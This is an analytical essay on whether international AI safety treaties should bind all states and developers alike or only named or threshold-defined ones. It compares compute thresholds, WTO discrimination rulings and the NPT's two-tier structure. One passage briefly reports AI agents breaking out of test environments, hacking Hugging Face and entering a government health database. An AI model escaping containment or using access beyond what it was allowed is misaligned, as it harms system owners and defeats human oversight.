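# Universal and targeted obligations in international AI safety regimes

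## What universal and targeted obligations are, and who disputes them in AI

An international AI safety regime is a set of rules that states agree on to keep the most capable AI systems from doing serious harm, along with any bodies that check whether states and companies comply. As of December 2026 there are proposals for such a regime, but no treaty requires anyone to test a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest level of capability. The drafters of a treaty will have to decide whom it binds. A universal obligation binds every state, or every developer, on the same terms. A targeted obligation binds only particular states or developers, identified by name or by description. States and firms with duties that others don't have tend to call those duties discriminatory, sometimes correctly.

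### One duty in four drafts

Take the duty to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A treaty could express it in any of these ways (the number and the names are only illustrations):

- Every developer must test its models before release.
- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations must test that model before release.
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek must test their models before release.
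- Every developer based in China must test its models before release.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic. The number of FLOPs used to train a model is a rough proxy for how capable it will be. A compute threshold is the number of training FLOPs above which a duty applies.

Only the every-developer draft is universal. The threshold draft is not, though its defenders might call it universal because anyone who crosses the line has to test. A rule that "any developer, if based in China, must test" has the same form and clearly doesn't treat everyone alike. The threshold draft and the list of four firms differ in how developers enter and leave the group each covers. A threshold creates an open class, which anyone who meets the criterion enters and anyone who stops meeting it leaves. A start-up that trains a big enough model next year comes under the duty, and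 a company that goes back to small models drops out. The list of four firms is a closed class, because its drafters fix the membership by name (some treaties do it by a past date instead) and no later conduct changes it. Google would stay on the list even if it gave up AI, and a fifth company would have no duty to test even if it trained a far more dangerous model than any of the four.

The class in the one-country draft is closed for the Chinese state, which has no way to leave it, but a firm can in principle leave by moving its headquarters.

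Treaties bind states, and states then bind firms, so a duty can be universal at one level and targeted at the other. Suppose a treaty requires every member to impose testing on any developers in its territory that exceed the threshold. Belize and the United States would have the same obligation, although Belize would have no developers to apply it to.

Formal discrimination is different treatment written into the rule. The named-firms and one-country drafts both contain it, because two companies with identical models get different duties depending on who they are. Discrimination in effect is harder to see because the rule's wording is neutral, but the burden falls mainly on one group without adequate justification. Even the every-developer draft can produce it. If a full set of tests costs $2 million, Google can easily afford it, but a university group with a small, harmless model will probably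 not release the model at all.

Exempting the university group would be differentiation, which means different treatment justified by a relevant difference between the cases. Most disputes over targeted duties are about which differences are relevant. Training compute is clearly, though imperfectly, related to how dangerous a model might be. Where a company is headquartered affects which government can compel it to act, but is very weak evidence of whether its model could help somebody build a weapon.

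A treaty with fair rules can still be applied unfairly. If an inspectorate opens cases against two Chinese companies for late tests but not against an American company that was just as late, that is selectivity, which means pursuing some cases and ignoring comparable ones. If it opens all three cases but accepts the American company's word while demanding outside proof from the Chinese companies, it is applying a double standard, which means judging like cases by different rules. Rewriting the treaty fixes neither problem unless the new text constrains the people who apply it.

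### Why a few developers make the question hard

Very few states have frontier AI, whereas most other dangers that states regulate are present in many countries. The Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* describes frontier capability as concentrated in a handful of companies and countries, with private actors still making most decisions about training data, safety and release. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability.

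If that is roughly right, the threshold draft and the named-firms draft cover nearly the same companies on the day they come into force. A government whose firms are covered can therefore reasonably suspect that the drafters chose the companies first and then set the threshold to include them. The drafts' coverage differs only later, when a new company reaches the frontier or an existing one leaves it.

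The concentration also means that a duty aimed at the source of the risk would fall mainly on the United States and China. The treaty would need both to sign, but they are also the states best placed to refuse. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (a model's trained parameters) and training processes. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both at present.

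Meanwhile, AI systems can cause harm outside the countries where they are developed. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts how Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. The Indian Express column points out that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that a regime governing only Western developers would not cover them. Governments with no frontier developer therefore have a stake in the rules, even where the rules require almost nothing of them.

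### Where governments stood in late 2026

China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance. In December 2024 its ambassador there, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, 2024) and that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. In a speech to the Council on 23 September 2026, Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides and said they particularly hurt the development of small and medium-sized countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu also asked for a larger voice for developing countries and promoted a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. On 24 November, Fu warned governments against overstretching the concept of national security and "inciting bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity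 should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

It is less clear how much of a universal regime Beijing would accept for itself, given the problem with verification. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) are sceptical in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, arguing that Beijing's language of inclusiveness wins it support in developing countries and that the spread of its regulatory standards would help Chinese companies sell their models, even if Chinese engagement has been more performance than substance. They write as advocates of American interests and recommend that Washington take part in the multilateral forums and shape them. China's objection to blocs may still have merit, but a rule that bound everyone without inspections would also serve China's interests.

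The US government rejects central international control of AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that a "global regulator" will not secure a prosperous future, and that other governments should legislate for their own people as Americans do for theirs (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). Unlike China, he objects to a global regime itself rather than to unfair treatment under one, so an even-handed regime would presumably be just as unwelcome. The administration offers partnership instead. In June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg urged countries to cooperate among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026), which is presumably close to what Fu means by a small circle.

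The Trump administration has attacked a scheme that sorted states into classes. In February 2026, Kratsios recalled that Trump had repealed the previous administration's "diffusion framework", an American rule that restricted AI exports and put partners such as India in a "second tier", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The administration rejects global governance but still deals with China directly. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a dedicated dialogue, the Indian Express column notes. The agreement is far narrower than a safety regime and involves no third country.

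A group of middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but no frontier AI developer, wants an international institution. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 21 countries and the European Commission back the group's September call. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. They want companies to test models before deployment and UN members to explore a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Of the four drafts, their proposal is closest to the threshold version, but it uses capability instead of compute and leaves the threshold itself to later negotiation.

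The United States, China, Britain, France and India did not sign. Britain and France are closer to the middle powers' position than that suggests. France called for an international framework at the Security Council. In *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the British foreign secretary said the UK would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". Standards that the G20 agrees might well be universal in reach, but a minority of the world's governments would have written them.

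Most developing countries have so far been outside the rooms where such texts take shape. The usual figure is 118, and it comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body took seven initiatives from outside the UN, among them the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), the G20's principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul safety summits. It then counted how many each country had joined. Of 193 countries, 118 had joined none. Here is how they divide by UN regional group:

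| Regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The seven countries that had joined all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. No other country could have joined all seven, because one of them was a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it also depends on the sample. The body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and developing countries do take part in texts of this kind.

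The count is also two years old, though the World Economic Forum was still using it in *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025). Participation has grown since. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (CADE, 2026) reports delegations from 163 countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. But attending a dialogue involves a country less than joining an agreement does, and the Dialogue is not a regulatory body, as Research ICT Africa points out in *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026).

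These countries also don't all want the same things. Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that the concentration of infrastructure, capital and models is dividing developing countries, since some can build their own capacity while others become dependent on a few foreign suppliers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many of them as having to choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, with little influence over the standards behind either.

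### Three kinds of complainant

People who call an AI regime discriminatory may be making quite different complaints, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

A state singled out by a rule objects to being treated as a danger because of who it is. China is the obvious example. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called in September for developers to slow down, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. China's foreign ministry replied by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). If Amodei is right, nationality is a relevant difference, because the same model would be more dangerous in some governments' hands than in others'. Someone who accepts his argument will see the one-country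 draft as differentiation, while the targeted government will see it as formal discrimination, and no technical evidence about the model will settle their disagreement. An open criterion partly meets China's complaint, provided China believes that nobody chose it with Chinese companies in mind.

Firms have a more commercial grievance. A company on a closed list pays for tests and waits for the results while a rival with an equally capable model releases it straight away. It also has no seat at a treaty negotiation and must rely on its government to speak for it. The leading American developers have mostly asked for rules, but of a kind that fits this worry. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed common global standards for testing models and OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed common standards for measuring capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation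 on frontier AI* (2026). In June OpenAI had already backed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, Gizmodo reported. A firm loses much less from a duty that binds all its competitors than from one that binds it alone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the same Council meeting that the biggest risk was asymmetry, including the gap "between a few companies and everyone else". For a firm outside that small group, a regime built around the needs of the largest labs could be a problem even if it did not cover smaller firms.

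States that had no part in writing the rules can object even to a text that treats everyone identically. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had no adequate part in shaping, and that Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Both want a say in the drafting, and neither was complaining of a duty that fell on their country and spared others. Replacing the named-firms draft with the threshold draft, or even the every-developer draft, would therefore not address their objection.

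A treaty between only the United States and China could resolve some of these complaints but not others. If it set the same threshold, tests and inspectors for both countries' developers, neither state could say the other had singled it out, and companies on both sides would face equal costs. But the treaty would also affect the other 191 members of the United Nations, which would never have seen a draft.

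## How trade law tells discrimination from justified difference

In a typical dispute over trade discrimination, a country bans a product to protect health or the environment, and foreign producers suspect that the real aim is to protect local producers. The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles such disputes, and its judges have developed the most detailed test for telling discrimination from justified differences in a safety rule. A panel hears each case first. Until 2019, a standing court called the Appellate Body heard any appeal, and most of the test comes from its rulings.

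### The test in the clove cigarette dispute

In 2009 the US Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as strawberry, chocolate and clove, because they appeal to young smokers. It exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes that Americans smoked came from Indonesia, whereas American companies made most of the menthol ones. Indonesia complained under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers mandatory rules about a product's characteristics. Under that agreement, a country must treat imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products or like products from any other country. The Appellate Body ruled for Indonesia in the WTO's *United States – Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes* (2012). Its reasoning comes down to four questions:

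1. Are the products alike?
2. Is the group of imports worse off than the group of domestic products?
3. Does the harm to imports come only from a legitimate regulatory distinction?
4. Is that distinction even-handed?

Products are alike if they compete closely enough with each other. A regulator's worries about a product matter at this stage only so far as they affect how it competes, for example because buyers avoid it. The appeal judges therefore rejected the approach of the panel, which had looked at the purpose of the ban and compared the cigarettes from the viewpoint of young smokers. They still found clove and menthol cigarettes alike, because both satisfy a nicotine addiction and both contain a flavouring that masks the harshness of tobacco.

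The judges then compared all like products from Indonesia with all like products made in the United States. One exporter's losses would not have proved much, because the agreement doesn't require equal treatment for every single product. Whether a rule mentions nationality doesn't matter much either, since a formal difference in treatment is "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for a breach. A rule can also breach the agreement by discriminating in effect. The comparison was easy in this case because clove cigarettes were illegal, while menthol cigarettes, with about 26 per cent of the American market, stayed on sale.

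Harm to imports is still lawful if it "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". To decide that, the judges examined the law's design and operation and asked whether it was even-handed, so the last two questions overlap in practice. Reducing youth smoking was a legitimate aim. But menthol makes tobacco easier to start on, just as clove does, so the reason for banning clove cigarettes applied equally to menthol ones. The United States replied that a menthol ban would burden the health system with millions of smokers in withdrawal and would create a black market. The judges answered that the addictive ingredient is nicotine, which those smokers could still get from ordinary cigarettes. This answers the concern about withdrawal better than the one about a black market, since some people would presumably want menthol enough to buy it illegally.

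The Appellate Body stressed that the United States could still ban clove cigarettes if it did so consistently with the agreement. Congress could have banned menthol cigarettes as well or allowed both, but it did neither, and the two governments settled in 2014 with menthol still exempt.

### The opening clause of GATT Article XX

The main treaty on trade in goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The trade law blog post *Questions on Impact of Cloves on GATT National Treatment* (2012) points out that the GATT's equal-treatment rule makes no exception for legitimate regulatory distinctions. Harm to the group of imports is enough for a breach, and the government then has to defend itself under Article XX, which lists acceptable purposes, including health, public morals and the conservation of natural resources.

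An opening clause sets a condition on every purpose on the list. According to the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, a government may not apply its measure as "a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as "a disguised restriction on international trade". The original American draft of 1946 had no such condition, and Britain proposed one to prevent abuse. Even a government with a good purpose and a fair-looking law can lose a dispute because of how it applies that law.

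The WTO case *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998) concerned a 1989 American law that banned shrimp from countries the State Department had not certified as protecting sea turtles adequately. American shrimp trawlers had to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. The Appellate Body accepted conservation as a valid purpose but found the discrimination both unjustifiable and arbitrary.

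Much of the problem was that the American rule was rigid. With few exceptions, a country whose trawlers might catch turtles could be certified only if it adopted essentially the American programme, whatever else it did to protect turtles and whatever the conditions in its own waters. Officials even turned away shrimp caught with approved devices if the country lacked a certificate, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to save turtles. The judges held that a government can discriminate by treating similar countries differently, but also by imposing a uniform rule without asking whether it suits conditions in other countries.

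The United States had also favoured some exporters over others. It negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas, but proposed no agreement to the four complainants until after the worldwide ban took effect. Fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to equip their fleets, and more help in getting the technology. Other countries had four months, including India, which estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States argued that better turtle excluder technology had made a shorter deadline possible, but the judges replied that governments still needed time and money to pass the rules and enforce them. The short deadline resulted from an American court's decision, but that did not excuse the United States, because a state is responsible for what its courts do. The certification procedure also gave applicants no hearing,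 written reasons or appeal, and a country learned of its rejection only by not finding itself on the published list.

The United States kept the ban but revised its guidelines so that countries could qualify with different programmes that were comparably effective. According to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), shrimp could also qualify if it came from boats certified as using the devices. American officials also opened talks on turtle protection with governments around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained to the WTO that the United States had still not complied, and lost in 2001. The judges urged the two countries to conclude an agreement that took local conditions into account, according to Just Food's *WTO tells US and Malaysia to end wrangles over shrimp turtle ruling*. The United States evidently had to negotiate seriously but did not have to reach an agreement,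 since Malaysia could otherwise have defeated the measure by refusing to sign one.

The European Union generally banned seal products but allowed those from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, and some from hunts to manage marine resources, as the WTO's *EC – Seal Products* (2021) summarises. Canada and Norway complained to the WTO. Inuit in any country could in principle use the indigenous exception, but Greenland got most of the benefit. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals but found that the indigenous exception failed the opening clause. *Sealing the Deal*, from the American Society of International Law, reports that the judges objected that the EU had not tried to improve animal welfare in indigenous hunts, that vague wording could let in products from commercial hunts, and that the EU could have done more to help Canadian Inuit qualify.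 In 2015 the EU removed the resource-management exception and required indigenous hunters to have due regard for animal welfare.

### Three invented AI rules

Suppose AI models count as goods, which is doubtful, and a country bans all models developed in China. A Chinese model and a domestic one that do the same jobs for the same customers would probably count as alike, and the ban clearly leaves the Chinese group worse off. Because the ban names the origin, the judges would have no neutral distinction to examine. The government could still plead Article XX, perhaps arguing that conditions differ because the Chinese state has more control over developers than other states do. But it would be rejecting even a Chinese model that had passed every test a domestic model must pass, much as the United States rejected shrimp caught with approved devices. A ban on any model whose developer must obey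 secret government orders would be easier to defend, although it might well cover some American models.

A dangerous-capability test that applied to all models would usually survive a trade-law challenge, even if foreign models failed it more often, as long as they failed because of their capabilities. The regulator could still lose because of how it ran the test, for example by ignoring equivalent tests that a developer had passed abroad, giving foreign firms four months to prepare when domestic firms had three years, or rejecting models without giving reasons or allowing an appeal.

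Suppose the same test exempts domestic models. If the exemption explicitly names them, it is formal discrimination and has the same problems as the ban. A more careful government might exempt models that hospitals already use, all of which are domestic. (American complaints about European digital rules also concern neutral criteria that mostly catch foreign firms.) The judges would then ask whether the exempt models were safer. If a hospital's model could help as much with making a pathogen as the foreign one, the exemption would closely resemble the one for menthol. It would be much easier to defend if the hospital models had already passed an equivalent test under medical rules and foreign developers could apply for the same approval.

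### Who decides which cases are alike

Even-handedness might also make states more willing to obey a rule. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the American international lawyer Thomas Franck asked why states follow most international rules most of the time, even though no world police force exists. He argued that legitimate rules exert a pull towards compliance, and that this pull depends partly on treating like cases alike. He accepted different treatment where a principle could explain it, which is close to the WTO's idea of a legitimate regulatory distinction.

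The three disputes are only weak evidence for this. The United States revised its shrimp guidelines and the EU revised its seal rules, but both may have done so only to avoid trade sanctions, which the complainants could otherwise have sought permission to impose. In the third dispute, the United States never gave up the menthol exemption.

A common objection is that powerful states decide which cases are alike. Likeness is open to argument. *Indigenous Interests and the Chapeau of Article XX* (2015) discusses "discrimination in respect of what?" in the seal dispute. If only animal welfare matters, exempting Inuit hunts looks arbitrary, but if Inuit livelihoods matter too, those hunts are unlike commercial ones. In the clove dispute, the panel and the Appellate Body defined likeness differently for the same two products. After the 1998 shrimp ruling, a range of WTO members accused the judges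 of usurping their rights and deciding on political grounds (Raghavan, *WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction*, 1998).

The United States lost two of these cases as defendant and the EU lost another, so I would not conclude from this that the powerful simply get their way.

Independent judges at least stop a strong state from ruling on its own case, but power probably matters more before a case begins. The United States could press other countries to refit their trawlers because they wanted access to its market, and Thailand could not have put the same pressure on the United States. A country with a large AI market would have similar leverage, and the states with the best testing laboratories would have the most influence over the criteria for judging two models equally dangerous.

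### Security, services and the missing court

A government that banned Chinese models would probably defend the ban on security grounds rather than under Article XX. GATT Article XXI lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including in a war or "other emergency in international relations". No panel had interpreted Article XXI before 2019, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025).

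Russia – Traffic in Transit changed this. Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Some shipments had to detour through checkpoints on the Belarusian border, and some needed identification seals and registration cards (Canadian Bar Association, *WTO panel*). The panel decided for itself that an emergency had existed since 2014, and it held that a state cannot turn just any concern into an essential security interest (quoted in Global Trade Relations, *Russia*). But it let the state judge whether a measure was necessary, subject only to good faith (Mayer Brown, 2019). Good faith requires only that the measures be "not implausible" as protection for those interests (quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, 2019). Russia met that standard and won, although the emergency arose from its own invasion of Ukraine.

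In an emergency, a ban on a rival's models would probably be lawful. It is much less clear that strategic rivalry between the United States and China counts as an emergency, and American controls on chip exports would raise the same doubt.

Customers use many AI models over the internet, so these models never cross a border as goods. The agreement applied in the clove dispute does not cover services, which fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. That treaty has general exceptions with the same opening clause as Article XX, as the legal scholar Lorand Bartels notes, but Japan's trade ministry, METI, says there are few precedents. A country owes foreign suppliers equal treatment only in the service sectors it has agreed to open. WTO members are still debating whether the rules on goods, services and intellectual property should apply to digital trade, according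 to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

Even a clear win might not be enforceable. The Appellate Body has been unable to function since 2019 because members have not agreed on new judges, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it to a body that cannot hear the case. The Mail & Guardian reports 25 of these "appeals into the void". Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that the United States made one in February 2026, after losing a dispute over tax credits. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. The United States says the Appellate Body created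 rights and obligations that members had never agreed to.

Some members have set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. By March 2026 it had 61 participants and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. China participates but the United States does not, so neither could use it against the other in a dispute over AI.

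## Treaties that divide states by name or by date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, sorts states by a date, whereas WTO judges expect a government to give a reason for treating like products differently. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so by then: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. India first tested in 1974, so it could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

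Under the treaty's definition, no state can join or leave the group of five nuclear-weapon states. Britain would still belong to it even if it dismantled its last warhead. Changing the cutoff date would take an amendment, which any of the five could veto. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to qualify.

### Duties on each side of the line

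| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May not transfer them to anyone or help other states to acquire them (Article I) | May not acquire or make them (Article II) |
| Inspections | No duty to accept any | Must accept them on all nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III) |
| Nuclear energy | A right to peaceful use (Article IV) | The same right |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith (Article VI) | The same duty |
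| Amendments | Each can veto one (Article VIII) | Only members of the inspectorate's board can veto one |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states have all volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but they choose which ones. The United States made its offer in 1967, partly to reassure West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries that inspections wouldn't put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The offers spread a little of the burden, but the inspections verify almost nothing, since a state that may lawfully have nuclear weapons has no reason to hide them in a civilian reactor.

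Article VI is supposed to make up for the inequality. It binds every party in the same words, although only states with nuclear weapons can do much about nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline. *Understanding the text of the treaty*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's annotated version, calls the preamble's disarmament aim vague and notes that tension must ease and trust must grow first. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them, but thirty years later the five nuclear-weapon states are holding no such negotiations.

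### The double-standard argument

India refused to sign the treaty and tested again in May 1998. Later that year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in the American journal Foreign Affairs. The argument of Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) goes roughly like this:

1. Every state's security matters equally.
2. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons because they believe the weapons deter attack.
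3. If deterrence works for them, it should also work for India, which has a nuclear-armed neighbour that attacked it in 1962 and no nuclear ally to protect it.
4. A regime that accepts nuclear weapons in five countries but condemns them in India therefore judges like cases by different rules.
5. The only fair arrangements are disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone.

The first three steps are fairly strong. India in 1998 arguably had more reason to fear a nuclear-armed neighbour than Britain did. The fourth step is weak because defenders of the treaty can argue that every additional nuclear state makes war, accident or theft more likely, and that the negotiators had to stop the count somewhere. On this view, stopping at five was better than stopping at fifteen, even if the five were no wiser or more peaceful than India and didn't deserve their position.

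This justifies having a line, but not keeping the same five states on the better side of it forever. The treaty required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely and without conditions. *A subtle call to greatness*, an article on American diplomacy at the 1995 conference, describes how the US delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of states to get this result. Singh thought the extension legitimised the five arsenals in perpetuity and left India no option but to build weapons openly. His complaint about the extension is stronger than his complaint about the 1967 cut-off, because a temporary inequality with a duty to end it is much easier to defend than a permanent one.

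Singh's argument also justifies more than India probably wanted. Pakistan tested two weeks after India and could have made the same five-step argument, as could any other state with a nuclear-armed rival.

Some critics doubt that discrimination was India's real motive. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, describes a dual strategy of building weapons while criticising the regime as discriminatory and calling for disarmament. A Himal Southasian article argued that India's security had improved in the decade before the tests, and that talk of fighting "nuclear apartheid" did not explain them. Both may be right about India's motives, but the regime could still be discriminatory.

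Israel built a bomb in secret in 1967, has never admitted to having one and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Article III does not require it to accept IAEA inspections. Iran joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state and has to accept them. The legal reason is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, but Iran can reasonably point out that the state with nuclear weapons has fewer duties than the state without them. Other members have a similar grievance about India, which stayed outside the treaty, built weapons and has been able to buy civilian nuclear technology since 2008, when the main supplier countries made an exception for it.

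Iran's conduct is also a relevant difference, though. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that the IAEA then found Iran in violation of its obligations. A state that has concealed nuclear work should expect closer inspection than one that hasn't. That doesn't settle whether anyone may bomb Iran's facilities, as the United States and Israel have done, or explain why Israel's arsenal attracts so little official pressure.

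### What non-nuclear states get out of it

One reply is that the treaty worked. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who runs a philanthropic programme on nuclear risk, cites President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. Since India's test in 1974, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired them, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

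It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. Robichaud compares its early years to a white picket fence, and several states with active weapons programmes declined to join. He also credits American and Soviet protection of allies, export controls, and the threat of sanctions or force. There is also a selection problem, because governments that didn't want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. *Durable institution under fire*, a review of the treaty's first fifty years, says the wider regime helped limit the spread of nuclear arms, and that seems a safe conclusion.

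The other reply is that non-nuclear states gain security from one another's restraint. Suppose two neighbours could each build a bomb. Both would be safer if neither did, but each fears being the only one without. If both join the treaty and accept inspections, each gets some assurance that the other isn't building one. Robichaud describes the NPT and the regional nuclear-weapon-free zones as solving this collective action problem. *A Broken Bargain*, from the British security think tank BASIC, likewise says the treaty rests partly on collective security among non-nuclear states. In return for its own restraint, a party gets the restraint of about 185 others. Most countries worry more about a neighbour than about the five nuclear-weapon states, so this could easily matter more to them than Article VI.

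The benefit is smaller for a state whose main rival is one of the five, as China is for India and Russia is for Ukraine. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for assurances and aid, and Russia later invaded it. A state can also gain from a treaty that is unfair to it, just as a worker can be better off with an underpaid job than with none.

### The 2026 Review Conference

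The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without a final document. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, did not put the last draft forward for adoption because he saw there was no consensus.

The main obstacle was a sentence saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran already had that duty, as did every other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme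 had been removed, apparently because Russia objected. Iran had some grounds to call the draft selective, since it named a state suspected of wanting nuclear weapons but left out one that had already tested them.

The United States replied that Iran was a violator and was holding the other members hostage. Iran has enriched uranium close to weapons grade and has not let inspectors into the sites that American aircraft bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

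The negotiations on disarmament went little better. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments from the drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the negotiators cut or weakened, including criticism of the expansion of arsenals, a reference to no first use, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. That last principle is the best available answer to Singh's complaint about 1995. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the conference's failure on the Iran war and on the five's resistance to serious talks about disarmament.

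The treaty itself remains in force, and its parties will next review it in 2031.

### Does perceived unfairness reduce cooperation?

Diplomats often warn that non-nuclear states will stop cooperating if the five don't disarm. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the five after the conference that it was wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain whatever the five did. Researchers call this claimed connection between disarmament and non-proliferation the linkage hypothesis.

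Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, tried to set out every argument for and against a link between the two. The link could be direct, if the behaviour of nuclear-weapon states led another state to seek a bomb, or indirect, if it made states with no interest in a bomb less willing to help stop others from getting one. Sceptics reply that governments decide about nuclear weapons for other reasons, such as regional rivalries. Some expect disarmament to encourage proliferation, because an ally that relies on American weapons for protection might want its own if the United States disarmed.

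Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation, but only modestly. In his summary of the work, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he calls fairness the strongest reason to expect a link. States that have not kept their original promise are asking non-nuclear states for new concessions, such as wider inspections. Psychological research suggests that people react strongly to unequal treatment, and some governments might withhold cooperation even when it would serve their interests. Knopf weighed arguments and did not measure the effect.

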